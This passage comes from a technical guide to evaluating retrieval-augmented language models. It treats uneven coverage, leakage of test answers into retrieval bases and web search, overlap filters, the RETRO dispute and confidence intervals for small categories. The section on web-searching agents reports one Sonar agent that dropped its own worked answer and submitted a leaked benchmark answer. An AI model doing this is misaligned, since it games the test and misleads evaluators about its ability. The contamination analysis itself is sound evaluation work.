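The most obvious remedy for uneven coverage is to store the same number of items for every category, but this does not guarantee equal coverage. In the invented legal test, the evaluator could cut contract, employment and tax law to 40 examples each, the number available for family law, and coverage could still be uneven. Krazius and colleagues gave each of their data sets 300 examples, and retrieval still helped some and slightly harmed others.

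Thinning also affects questions unequally. If the evaluator keeps a random share *f* of the items, a question with *m* useful items still has at least one with probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵐ*.

Removing four fifths of the base leaves a question with one useful item a 20% chance of remaining covered, and a question with five a 67% chance. A category full of near-duplicates can therefore keep most of its coverage after losing most of its items. The smaller base also contains fewer distracting items, so *r* may rise as *c* falls. Thinning is most informative when the evaluator does it in several steps and measures coverage again at each one, to see whether accuracy falls along with coverage.

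Reporting results by coverage level doesn't require changing the system. In the invented legal test, a lawyer sorted the questions by their closest stored example. Retrieval added 23.3 points on the 180 questions with a stored example on the same point of law, and 3.3 points on the other 60.

Suppose we break the lawyer's results down by field. The table shows how many more correct answers each field would have if these two gains applied everywhere.

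| Field | Questions with a useful example | Coverage | Additional answers expected | Additional answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 72 of 80 | 90% | 17.1 | 20 |
| Employment | 50 of 60 | 83% | 12.0 | 12 |
| Tax | 35 of 50 | 70% | 8.7 | 8 |
| Family | 18 of 30 | 60% | 4.6 | 3 |
| Maritime | 3 of 12 | 25% | 1.0 | 3 |
| Space | 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.7 | −2 |
| **Total** | **180 of 240** | **75%** | **44** | **44** |

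The total number of correct answers matches the expected total by construction, but the numbers for individual fields could differ. Each field is within three answers of its expected number, so differences in coverage are enough to explain most of the pattern. Maritime law has some coverage, even though no stored examples are labelled as maritime law.

Like the difference in gains, this method can mislead if retrieval would help one field more than another at the same level of coverage.

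Scoring the search and the answers separately takes the most work, but it identifies what needs fixing. The evaluator can estimate each quantity in turn:

1. For *c*, look through the whole base for useful material, without relying on the system's own search program.
2. For *r*, count how often the search program retrieves useful material for the covered questions.
3. For *u*, measure accuracy on the questions for which it does.
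4. For *b*, measure accuracy on the remaining questions, with whatever the program retrieved still in the prompt.

Asking the same questions twice, first with useful material supplied by hand and then with irrelevant passages in its place, gives a fairer comparison of *u* and *b* because difficulty stays the same.

*Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) proposes a shorter version, the "utilization ratio". It takes the questions that a model gets wrong without retrieval, measures the share it gets right with retrieval, and divides this by the share of questions for which the correct answer is available. If retrieval corrects 30% of the wrong answers and the correct answer is available for 60% of questions, the ratio is 50%.

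Both percentages should come from the same questions, since the questions a model gets wrong may be less well covered than the rest. The ratio also counts lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that guesses afresh will correct about a quarter of its wrong answers even if it retrieves nothing useful. In a poorly covered category the divisor is small, so these guesses can make a model look very good at using evidence even when it received none.

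## Test questions and answers that leak into the retrieval base

A model can also score well in a category because the retrieval base contains test questions and their answers. If the search program fetches a page with both, the model only has to copy the answer, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do on new questions. Leakage can inflate accuracy more here than in a closed-book run, because a search program can find the same page every time, while a model may not retain a test question that it saw once in training.

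### Coverage, source text and leaked answers

Suppose a test question asks whether a buyer can claim for machine parts that arrived ten days late. A textbook chapter on late delivery explains the rule, but the model still has to apply it. The court judgment that the question's facts came from helps much more, because it works through the same dispute. If an exam-preparation page prints the question with its answer, the model can simply copy the answer.

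The textbook chapter is useful coverage, and the exam page is leakage. The court judgment could be either, depending on what the test is for. It belongs in the retrieval base if a law firm wants to know whether its system can find and read the right judgment, but in a test of legal reasoning it gives away most of the answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Valyu, a commercial search agent that can search PubMed, on 100 questions from PubMedQA. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* gives the leakage rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another. PubMedQA takes its questions from PubMed abstracts and normally gives the model the abstract to read, so some of this leakage may simply be the agent finding that abstract.

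### How overlap filters work

Evaluators usually look for leaked text by comparing the wording of passages with that of the test. One simple filter removes any passage that shares 13 consecutive words with the question. Two authors will rarely write the same 13 words in a row by chance, although both may quote the same statute.

A second filter uses Jaccard similarity. It lists every run of 13 words in each text, which gives two sets *A* and *B*, and divides the number of runs they share by the number that occur in either:

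*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The filter removes a passage if *J* is above a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. A third method finds the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts share, and often divides its length by the length of the question.

These methods can give different results for the same page. The table compares a 40-word question, which contains 28 overlapping runs of 13 words, with five invented passages.

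| Passage | Shares a run of 13 words? | Jaccard similarity | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone, word for word | Yes | 100% | 40 words |
| The question plus a 20-word answer | Yes | 58% | 40 words |
| The question inside a 256-word passage | Yes | 11% | 40 words |
| The question with every tenth word changed | No | 0% | 9 words |
| Another 40-word question that quotes 13 words of the same statute | Yes | 2% | 13 words |

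A Jaccard filter with a threshold of 70% catches the first passage, which is harmless because it has no answer, but misses the second, which has one. The second passage's extra words add to its set of runs, so the runs it shares with the question make up a smaller fraction of the total. Jaccard similarity works well for finding near-identical documents of similar length, but poorly for finding a short question inside a longer page.

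Both filters that use runs of 13 words miss the fourth passage, although only four of its 40 words have changed. The longest common substring does little better, since it scores the harmless quotation from a statute higher than this passage. A full paraphrase or a translation would be even harder to catch, and the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed nearly all the reworded questions.

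A search for shared runs of 13 words also misses leaked questions that are shorter than that. For example, "Who played pink in pink floyd the wall" has eight words.

Filtering a very large base takes a lot of computation, but evaluators can avoid most of it. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a base of 1.4 trillion tokens. They retrieved the 1,000 best matches for each question, then filtered only those. As long as enough passages remain, the model receives the same ones it would have if they had filtered the whole base.

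### The dispute over RETRO

An early disagreement about leakage concerned RETRO, a language model from DeepMind that looks up similar passages as it predicts text. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave it a retrieval base of 1.75 trillion tokens. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO did better than models with 178 and 280 billion parameters on most parts of a large collection of test texts.

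Borgeaud and colleagues drew their retrieval base from the same kinds of sources as the test texts, so they removed documents whose Jaccard similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. A lot of overlap remained. One test used Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with retrieval from Wikipedia and 3.92 with retrieval from the full base. The researchers had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, but parts of the articles evidently remained elsewhere in the full base, and the researchers attribute the 3.92 partly to this overlap.

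They then measured how much the leakage affected the model's scores. They split the test texts into chunks of up to 64 tokens, found the ten most similar passages in the training data for each chunk, and recorded the longest run of tokens the chunk shared with any of them. They divided this length by 64 to get an overlap between 0 and 1, and could then score the model only on chunks below a given overlap.

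RETRO gained more from high overlap than an ordinary model did, as we would expect from a model that can copy. But retrieval still helped at the strictest overlap limit, 12.5%, where a chunk shared at most eight consecutive tokens with its closest matches. It also helped on Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after the researchers collected the base. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO could generalise from retrieved text and that leakage explained only a modest part of its gains.

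Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues disagreed in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). They built a smaller version of RETRO with 425 million parameters and 52 billion tokens of data, about 2.5% of the original amount. They measured its loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on code from GitHub and by only 3% on Wikipedia.

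They then sorted individual tokens instead of whole chunks. For each token, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also occurred in a retrieved passage. If the test text reads "a buyer can reject the goods" and the passage contains "may reject the goods", the word "goods" has an overlap of three.

Retrieval helped with some tokens that had an overlap of zero and hurt with others, and the net effect was slightly negative. It helped on average at every higher overlap, and it almost never hurt at overlaps of three or more. At an overlap of five, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains came almost entirely from copying.

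The two findings are compatible. Even if a 64-token chunk shares no run longer than eight tokens with any passage, it can still contain seven copied runs of eight, separated by single new tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore showed that RETRO did not depend on copying long passages, but they did not show that it did more than copy names and short phrases.

The token analysis shows where the gains were, but "copying" may be too strong a word for some of them. If a model reads a passage about Napoleon's first exile and then correctly completes a differently worded sentence with "Elba", it has used the passage as a reader would. The word still counts as overlap because it appears in the passage. A single overlapping token may also be a common word such as "the".

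The result for tokens with no overlap is harder to dismiss. If the model had learned something more general from the retrieved text, we would expect it to be better at predicting at least some words that the passages did not contain. The tokens with no overlap include those in the first chunk of each text, for which RETRO retrieves nothing, but these can only make a gain smaller, not turn it into a loss.

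A larger model with the original base might have done better. Both versions of RETRO also use an older design that processes retrieved text through special layers, so the results may not hold for current models, which read retrieved text in the prompt. The method is more useful to an evaluator than the result, because it can show whether retrieval improves only the parts of an answer that appear in the retrieved text.

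### What filtering does to test scores

Rerunning a test with stricter filters shows how much of the retrieval gain depends on text that matches the test. Shao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B and MassiveDS, comparing no filter, a standard filter and an aggressive one that removed any document sharing eight consecutive words with the test text.

The model predicted web text much better without a filter, and its predictions got worse as the filter got stricter. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from shared wording. Some of the benefit remained with the aggressive filter, much as in the original RETRO study.

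On Natural Questions, filtering made little difference. Shao and colleagues suggest that the retrieval base contained few of these questions. The filtering result is weak evidence for this, because many of the questions are too short to contain a run of 13 words, and the aggressive filter could catch a question only if a page repeated it almost in full.

Their results on Natural Questions support the same conclusion better. Retrieval from all of MassiveDS raised the score from 26.6 to 34.6, and retrieval from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia alone raised it by the same amount. The annotators found the answers in Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain the questions, so the gain probably came from source text rather than leaked answers.

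Leakage mattered more in the web search test by Lyu and colleagues, who also built CompactDS, the base of twelve sources. They gave Llama 3.1 8B text from Google results before and after removing every paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question. They also blocked Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data sets.

| Test | No retrieval | Unfiltered web results | Filtered web results | Share of the gain lost |
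|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 55% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 41% |

More than half of the apparent benefit of web search disappeared on the first two tests. The true effect of leakage could be smaller, since the filter also removes paragraphs that quote part of a question and then explain the subject. It could also be larger, because the filter misses paraphrased copies.

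The researchers used a looser filter for CompactDS than for web search, removing only paragraphs with a Jaccard similarity above 70%. A paragraph with a 40-word question followed by 12 or more words of answer would pass this filter. Their comparison between CompactDS and filtered web search is therefore somewhat uneven. But CompactDS scored 75.3% on MMLU and 53.1% on MMLU-Pro, higher than even unfiltered web search. Looser filtering could explain this lead only if CompactDS contained many leaked questions.

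Removing matching text can raise scores as well as lower them. When Lyu and colleagues compared eight of their sources before and after filtering, scores fell slightly on MMLU and MMLU-Pro but rose clearly on the MATH competition problems. They suspect that repeated fragments of a problem interfere with the model's written reasoning.

### Answers that agents find on the web

An agent that searches the live web can find copies of a test that its evaluator doesn't know about. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) checked the logs of three commercial Sonar agents for copies of test questions hosted on Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the data set and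 gave the data set's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the leaked questions than on the others. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the leaked questions. But leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the agents the same questions again.

Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the first comparison had hidden, probably because the leaked questions were harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a fall of 15% on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by at most half a point. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that one point can change the ranking on this test.

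Leaked questions and answers may also come from sites other than Hugging Face. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, but stayed well above the scores without search. The drop may have come from excluding copies and discussions of the questions, legitimate newer pages, or both. The date filter also relied on incomplete information about when pages appeared.

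Wang and colleagues looked for leaks beyond known data sets. They studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose logs show every search and page visit, on five medical tests and a set of biology and chemistry questions. They distinguish three levels of leakage and detect each in a different way:

- *Metadata leakage* means that the search results include a page that seems to belong to a test. A program compares web addresses with a list of patterns, such as the names of data sets and flashcard websites.
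- *Question leakage* means that a page the agent opens contains the question's wording but not its answer. A program finds the longest common substring and divides it by the length of the question.
- *Answer leakage* means that the page contains both. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgement, with instructions to reject similar questions that differ in details such as the patient's age.

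Metadata leakage is a loose signal because its patterns include the words "test" and "question", which could match the address of a page about blood tests. The check for answer leakage is much more reliable. On 160 questions that people also labelled, it found 83% of the leaked answers and produced no false positives.

The table shows how often the agent found a leaked answer and how accurate it was, calculated from the reported results. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams and MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medicine. HLE-149 is the set of biology and chemistry questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam.

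| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct when the answer leaked | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 481 of 507 (95%) | 85% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 41 of 42 (98%) | 95% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 76% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 33 of 34 (97%) | 91% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 23% |
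| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 40% |

Once the agent had found an answer, its accuracy was over 95% on three of the six tests and nearly that on MedMCQA, but lower on Medbullets and MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues report that it was over 95% however difficult the test. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order from the test, which can mislead an agent that copies the letter of the answer.

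They also report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions without any sign of leakage. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which raised its overall score by at most two percentage points. Most of the other questions with signs of leakage had only a suspicious web address in the search results, so the rest of the difference may have nothing to do with leakage.

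### When leaked questions differ in difficulty

The 4% figure also depends on the assumption that questions with and without leakage are equally difficult. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but some of their results suggest that it is wrong. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90% on questions without leakage and only 62% on those where it found the question but not the answer. The agent probably searched for longer when a question was hard, and so had more chances to come across a copy of it. Reading the question a second time is unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

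The bias could also go the other way. Websites may copy popular exam questions so often that the model learned the answers in training and would have done well on them without search.

On MedMCQA, the inflation depends heavily on how many of the 507 leaked questions the agent would have answered correctly without the leak. If those questions were as easy for it as the rest, the leaked answers raised its score by about 2.5 points. If it would have answered only 72% of them correctly, which is its accuracy on the whole test without search, the leaked answers raised its score by 5.4 points, more than the reported maximum.

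On the same questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 8% just before it found a leaked answer to 90% just after on MedQA, and from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA. These increases overstate the effect, because the researchers counted a step without an answer as wrong and the agent might have reached the right answer later anyway. Still, accuracy did not rise with every step, and on MedQA it fell from 48% to 31% after a suspicious web address appeared in the results.

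A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only two correct answers, whether through leaked pages or others.

### How leakage distorts a category table

Leakage depends on where questions come from and how long they have been public. Wang and colleagues found the most leakage in MedMCQA, whose questions circulate on exam-preparation websites, and the least in MedXpertQA, which dates from 2025. Leakage can also differ between categories of a single test for the same reasons. For example, a legal test might take its contract questions from past exams but have an expert write new questions on space law.

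If the answers to a share *l* of a category's questions have leaked, the category's accuracy rises by

*l* × (*e* − *a*),

where *e* is the system's accuracy on those questions when it finds the answer and *a* is what its accuracy on them would have been otherwise. Suppose that *e* is 95% and *a* is 60% in both fields, and that answers have leaked for 24% of the contract questions and 1% of the space law questions. Leakage then adds 8.4 points to contract law and 0.4 to space law. A system that is equally good at both would appear to be eight points better at contract law.

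As with uneven coverage, subtracting the closed-book score does not remove this difference. If the leaked pages were also in the training data, they may have raised the closed-book score too, and the retrieval gain will then include only part of the leakage's effect.

A little leakage can also matter more in a hard category. The agent found leaked answers to a larger share of questions on MedQA than on HLE-149, but it answered 91% of the remaining MedQA questions correctly, compared with 23% on HLE-149.

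Filters can also distort the results. A filter that matches runs of 13 words can easily find copies of a question that describes a patient at length, because the question contains many such runs, but it misses copies of a one-line question. In a field such as tax law, where questions and textbooks quote the same statutes, a strict filter may remove passages that teach the subject. Evaluators should therefore report how many passages the filter removed in each category, along with the scores before and after filtering.

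### Sealed search, private questions and published logs

One remedy is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents that every system searches. The evaluator can filter the collection, and others can later repeat the test on the same documents. But the results depend on what the collection covers, and the filter can miss paraphrased copies. A restricted source isn't necessarily free of leakage either. Valyu found no leaked answers on MedQA, but many on PubMedQA, whose source it could search.

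Blocking known websites takes less work and keeps the rest of the web available. In the study by Han and colleagues, blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, and copies on other sites remained accessible. A date limit should remove copies posted after the test came out, but not the old exam pages that a test such as MedMCQA took its questions from.

Keeping the questions private gives better protection, because the agent can't look up unpublished questions. The source text may still be public, though, and outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. Testing a commercial agent also sends the questions to the company that runs it and perhaps to its search provider.

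Requiring users to register before they can download a test is a weaker measure, because they can then upload copies without the access restrictions. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam that users had uploaded this way. Research papers can also spread test questions by printing them as samples.

Published search logs let other people find leakage and recalculate the scores, although they do not prevent it. The logs need to include the queries, the pages and what the agent read on them. Gemini Deep Research provided only summaries and the addresses it had visited, so Wang and colleagues had to work out which pages matched which questions and confirm the leaks by hand. Logs can also become a new source of leaked answers, which is why Han and colleagues blacked out the answer in an example they printed. An evaluator could publish the web addresses and the result for each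 question immediately, and hold back the full text until the test is no longer in use.

A new test can combine private questions with a sealed collection, which then can't contain copies of the questions. For a public test already in wide use, an evaluator can search the logs for leaked answers, block the pages that contain them and ask the affected questions again. Doing this for each category shows how much of that category's gain from retrieval came from the leaked pages.

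## Categories with few questions

Each of these checks splits a test into parts by field, overlap, coverage or leakage, and the smallest parts often matter most. In the invented legal test, the two fields without stored examples have only 12 and 8 questions, so their scores may depend heavily on which questions the evaluator chose. Few evaluators report this uncertainty. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics.

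### The margin around an accuracy

Statisticians treat the questions in a category as a random sample of all the questions an evaluator could have asked about it. The standard error measures how much accuracy would vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions,

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. In large samples, the measured accuracy falls within this margin of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The system's maritime accuracy of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/12) = 12.5 points, so its margin is 24.5 points. For space law the margin is 30 points, which gives a range from −5% to 55%. Accuracy can't be negative, so the formula fails with so few questions.

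The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true accuracy from which the observed score would not be too surprising:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For maritime law the centre is (0.75 + 0.16)/1.32 = 69% and the interval extends 22 points either way, from 47% to 91%. The centre is always closer to 50% than the observed accuracy, and the interval never goes below 0% or above 100%.

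| Field | Correct with retrieval | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 68 of 80 | 85% | 76–91% |
| Employment | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68–88% |
| Tax | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |
| Family | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Maritime | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| Space | 2 of 8 | 25% | 7–59% |
| Maritime and space | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |

The system's accuracy on maritime law could be as high as its accuracy on contract law, or lower than its accuracy on family law. It could be guessing on space law or answering correctly more than half the time.

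### Which intervals work in small samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple standard error for most evaluations. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Miller's derivation assumes a large number of questions. But even in a large test, many categories have fewer than 100 questions.

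Arawjo compared methods for calculating 95% intervals by simulating right-or-wrong scores with true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The table shows how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers and measures how much accuracy varies across the samples.

| Method | 15 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
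|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Simple standard error | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |

The simple method does worst near 0% and 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will answer 15 out of 15 questions correctly about 74% of the time. The simple standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true value. Arawjo's simulations included many such extreme cases. On samples of 15 questions from real benchmark results, the simple interval contained the full benchmark's accuracy 85% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%.

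Arawjo built the recommended methods into evalstats, a free Python package that chooses an interval to suit the data. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report them for maritime and space law combined but not for either category alone.

The choice of method can also change the conclusion when comparing two fields. Maritime accuracy is 50 points higher than space accuracy, and the simple formula gives this gap a margin of error of 39 points, so the gap appears to be real. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways 11 correct answers could fall among the 20 questions, gives a *p*-value of 6.5%. This is the probability of a split at least this unlikely if the system were equally good at both fields. It is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a gap this large could be due to chance.

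None of these intervals accounts for biased grading. If a language model grades free-text answers and is stricter about maritime law than about other subjects, adding questions will not remove the bias. evalstats can correct for a biased grader using a random sample of human grades, but its main comparison needs at least 15 human grades and 50 items in total, which few small categories have.

### The margin on the difference in gains

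The 14.5-point difference in gains between covered and uncovered fields is even less certain, because it combines four accuracies. If the runs with and without retrieval were independent, the squared standard errors would add up:

| Questions | Run | Accuracy | Squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 covered | Closed-book | 56.4% | 0.0011 |
| 220 covered | With retrieval | 75.9% | 0.0008 |
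| 20 uncovered | Closed-book | 50.0% | 0.0125 |
| 20 uncovered | With retrieval | 55.0% | 0.0124 |

The total is 0.0268, so the standard error is √0.0268 ≈ 0.164, or 16.4 points, and the margin is 32 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about −18 to +47 points, so we can't tell from the table whether retrieval helps more in the covered fields.

The 20 uncovered questions contribute about 93% of the total variance. Adding 60 more maritime and space questions would roughly halve the margin of error, while adding thousands of contract questions would hardly reduce it.

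### Comparing answers question by question

The runs with and without retrieval use the same questions, so they are not really independent. A hard question is likely to be hard in both. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question, which is equivalent to

SE(paired) = √[SE₁² + SE₀² − 2*r*·SE₁·SE₀],

where *r* is the correlation between the scores in the two runs. The more the runs agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the margin.

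For right-or-wrong answers, only the questions that changed matter. If retrieval corrects *b* of *n* answers and spoils *c*, the standard error of the gain is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

The invented table gives only totals, but these set a minimum number of changed answers. At that minimum, retrieval corrected 43 answers in the covered fields and made none wrong, while in the uncovered fields it corrected three maritime answers and made two space law answers wrong. The margin of error on the difference in gains is then about 22 points, a third less than before but still more than 14.5. Any further changes would widen it.

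A paired test can also show whether a category's gain could be due to chance. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split between corrected and spoiled answers at least as lopsided as the one observed, if both were equally likely. Arawjo recommends the mid-*p* version, which gives half weight to the exact split observed, because the standard version is too conservative in small samples. For maritime law, three corrected answers and none spoiled give a *p*-value of 12.5%. Five corrected and two spoiled would produce the same score but a *p*-value of 29%.

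In space law, the test could not have found a significant effect. Without retrieval, the system had four right answers and four wrong ones, so at most retrieval could have corrected all four wrong answers or spoiled all four right ones. Either outcome would give a *p*-value of 6.25%. An evaluator can do this calculation after the closed-book run to find out whether the category is too small before starting the run with retrieval.

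The contract result is much clearer. Retrieval could have corrected as few as 20 answers and introduced no errors, or corrected as many as 32 and introduced 12 errors. The *p*-value is below 1% in either case.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. But test authors often write several questions about one passage or court judgment, and a model that misreads that text may get all of them wrong.

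Suppose the 12 maritime questions concern four judgments, with three questions about each, and the system correctly answers all the questions about three of the judgments and none about the fourth. The accuracy is still 75%, but the evaluator has learned about four cases rather than 12. The Wilson interval for three out of four is 30% to 95%, compared with 47% to 91% for nine out of 12.

Real groups usually fall between complete agreement and independence. Miller gives a clustered standard error for these cases:

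SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where *s̄* is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller measured the effect of clustering using Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the clustered error was almost twice the simple one. On the RACE-H reading test, it was only 10% larger.

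Retrieval can also create groups of related questions. If six contract questions all retrieve the same mislabelled case, the system may fail all six for that one reason. An evaluator could therefore group questions by their nearest stored example as well as by source. The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups, so it won't be reliable for a category with only four judgments.

### How many questions a category needs

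The standard error is largest when accuracy is 50%, so an evaluator can plan for that case. A margin *m* requires

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25/*m*²

questions. That is 97 questions for a margin of 10 points, 385 for a margin of 5 and 1,068 for a margin of 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

These numbers apply to a single accuracy. For a margin of 10 points on a difference in gains, the evaluator needs up to 385 questions in each group if the runs are independent. With paired runs, 154 in each group are enough if retrieval changes whether the answer is right on one question in five.

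A margin equal to the expected effect is still too wide for reliable detection. If the true difference is 10 points and the margin is also 10, the measured difference will exceed the margin only about half the time. To detect a true difference *δ* 80% of the time, Miller's formula requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*δ*²,

where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. This is about twice as many questions as the margin alone would suggest. For the difference in gains, the variances of the two groups add together. Detecting a true difference of 14.5 points would take up to about 370 questions in each group with independent runs, or about 150 with pairing and one change in five. The invented test has 20 uncovered questions.

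In one example, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, but the calculation seems to contain a slip. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. With 1/12, the answer is about 727. Miller's advice to write at least 1,000 questions for a new test is still sensible, since small differences between models are common.

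Asking the same question several times can also help. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging two answers to each question then cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Even with unlimited repeats, 12 maritime questions would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The evaluator must average the repeats for each question before calculating the standard error, because counting 12 questions asked ten times as 120 questions would make the result look far too precise.

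Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a lower temperature, the model may always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness in the answers but increases the differences between questions, which asking each question repeatedly can't average out.

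Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, drew small sets of questions from larger benchmarks and checked whether each set ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. With ten random MMLU questions, the order matched at least 80% of the time only for models 20 points apart. With about 250 questions, differences of 2 points or less were enough.

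This standard is looser than a 95% interval, since a coin toss would give the right order half the time, and it compares models rather than categories. Still, it suggests that eight space questions could reliably rank only systems with very different abilities.

Anchor Points, a method for choosing a small set of test questions, groups questions by how confidently earlier models answered them and takes one from each group. With ten questions it did much better than random selection, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU. The advantage over random selection had largely disappeared by 250 questions. Such methods may also mislead an evaluator looking for unfamiliar cases, because a question that is typical for earlier models may not be typical for a system with retrieval.

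### What 78 biology questions can show

Lyu and colleagues broke down their results on GPQA, the graduate science test, by subject. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4% in biology. When it retrieved from one of the twelve sources in CompactDS at a time, its score ranged from 37.2% with books to 53.8% with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A reader could easily conclude that retrieving from Wikipedia improves the model's answers in biology and that retrieving from books makes them worse.

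The scores imply that there were 78 biology questions. Each biology score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 78, and the physics and chemistry scores fit 187 and 183 questions, which brings the total to GPQA's 448. Without retrieval, the model would then have answered 37 of the 78 correctly. The Wilson interval for that score, 37% to 58%, includes the score for every source.

A paired comparison would be fairer, because all the runs used the same questions. With Wikipedia, the model answered five more questions correctly. McNemar's mid-*p* test would count this gain as significant only if Wikipedia corrected five answers and made no correct answer wrong. If it corrected six and made one wrong, the *p*-value would be 7%. With books, the model answered eight fewer questions correctly, which would be significant only if no more than 16 answers changed in total. Each of these conditions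 seems unlikely, since the model reasons in writing before it answers and new passages can easily alter that reasoning.

Comparing only the best and worst of twelve sources also exaggerates the difference. If changing the source passages altered answers only at random, and the model's chance of success again varied evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the best and worst of the twelve scores would differ by about 15 points on average. The actual difference was about 17 points, so chance alone could account for nearly all of it.

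Lyu and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions from smaller changes. Removing PubMed from the full base lowered the biology score by 3.9 points (three questions), which they cite as evidence that diverse sources are crucial. Removing the filtered web pages raised it by 5.1 points (four questions), which they take as a sign that the search sometimes retrieves unhelpful passages. Both explanations may be true, but the biology scores barely support them.

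With retrieval from CompactDS, Llama 3.3 70B answered four fewer biology questions correctly, Mistral 7B five fewer and Qwen3 8B three fewer, while the score of Llama 3.1 8B did not change. No model improved, which suggests that CompactDS doesn't help much with these questions. But all four models answered the same 78 questions, so their results are not independent.

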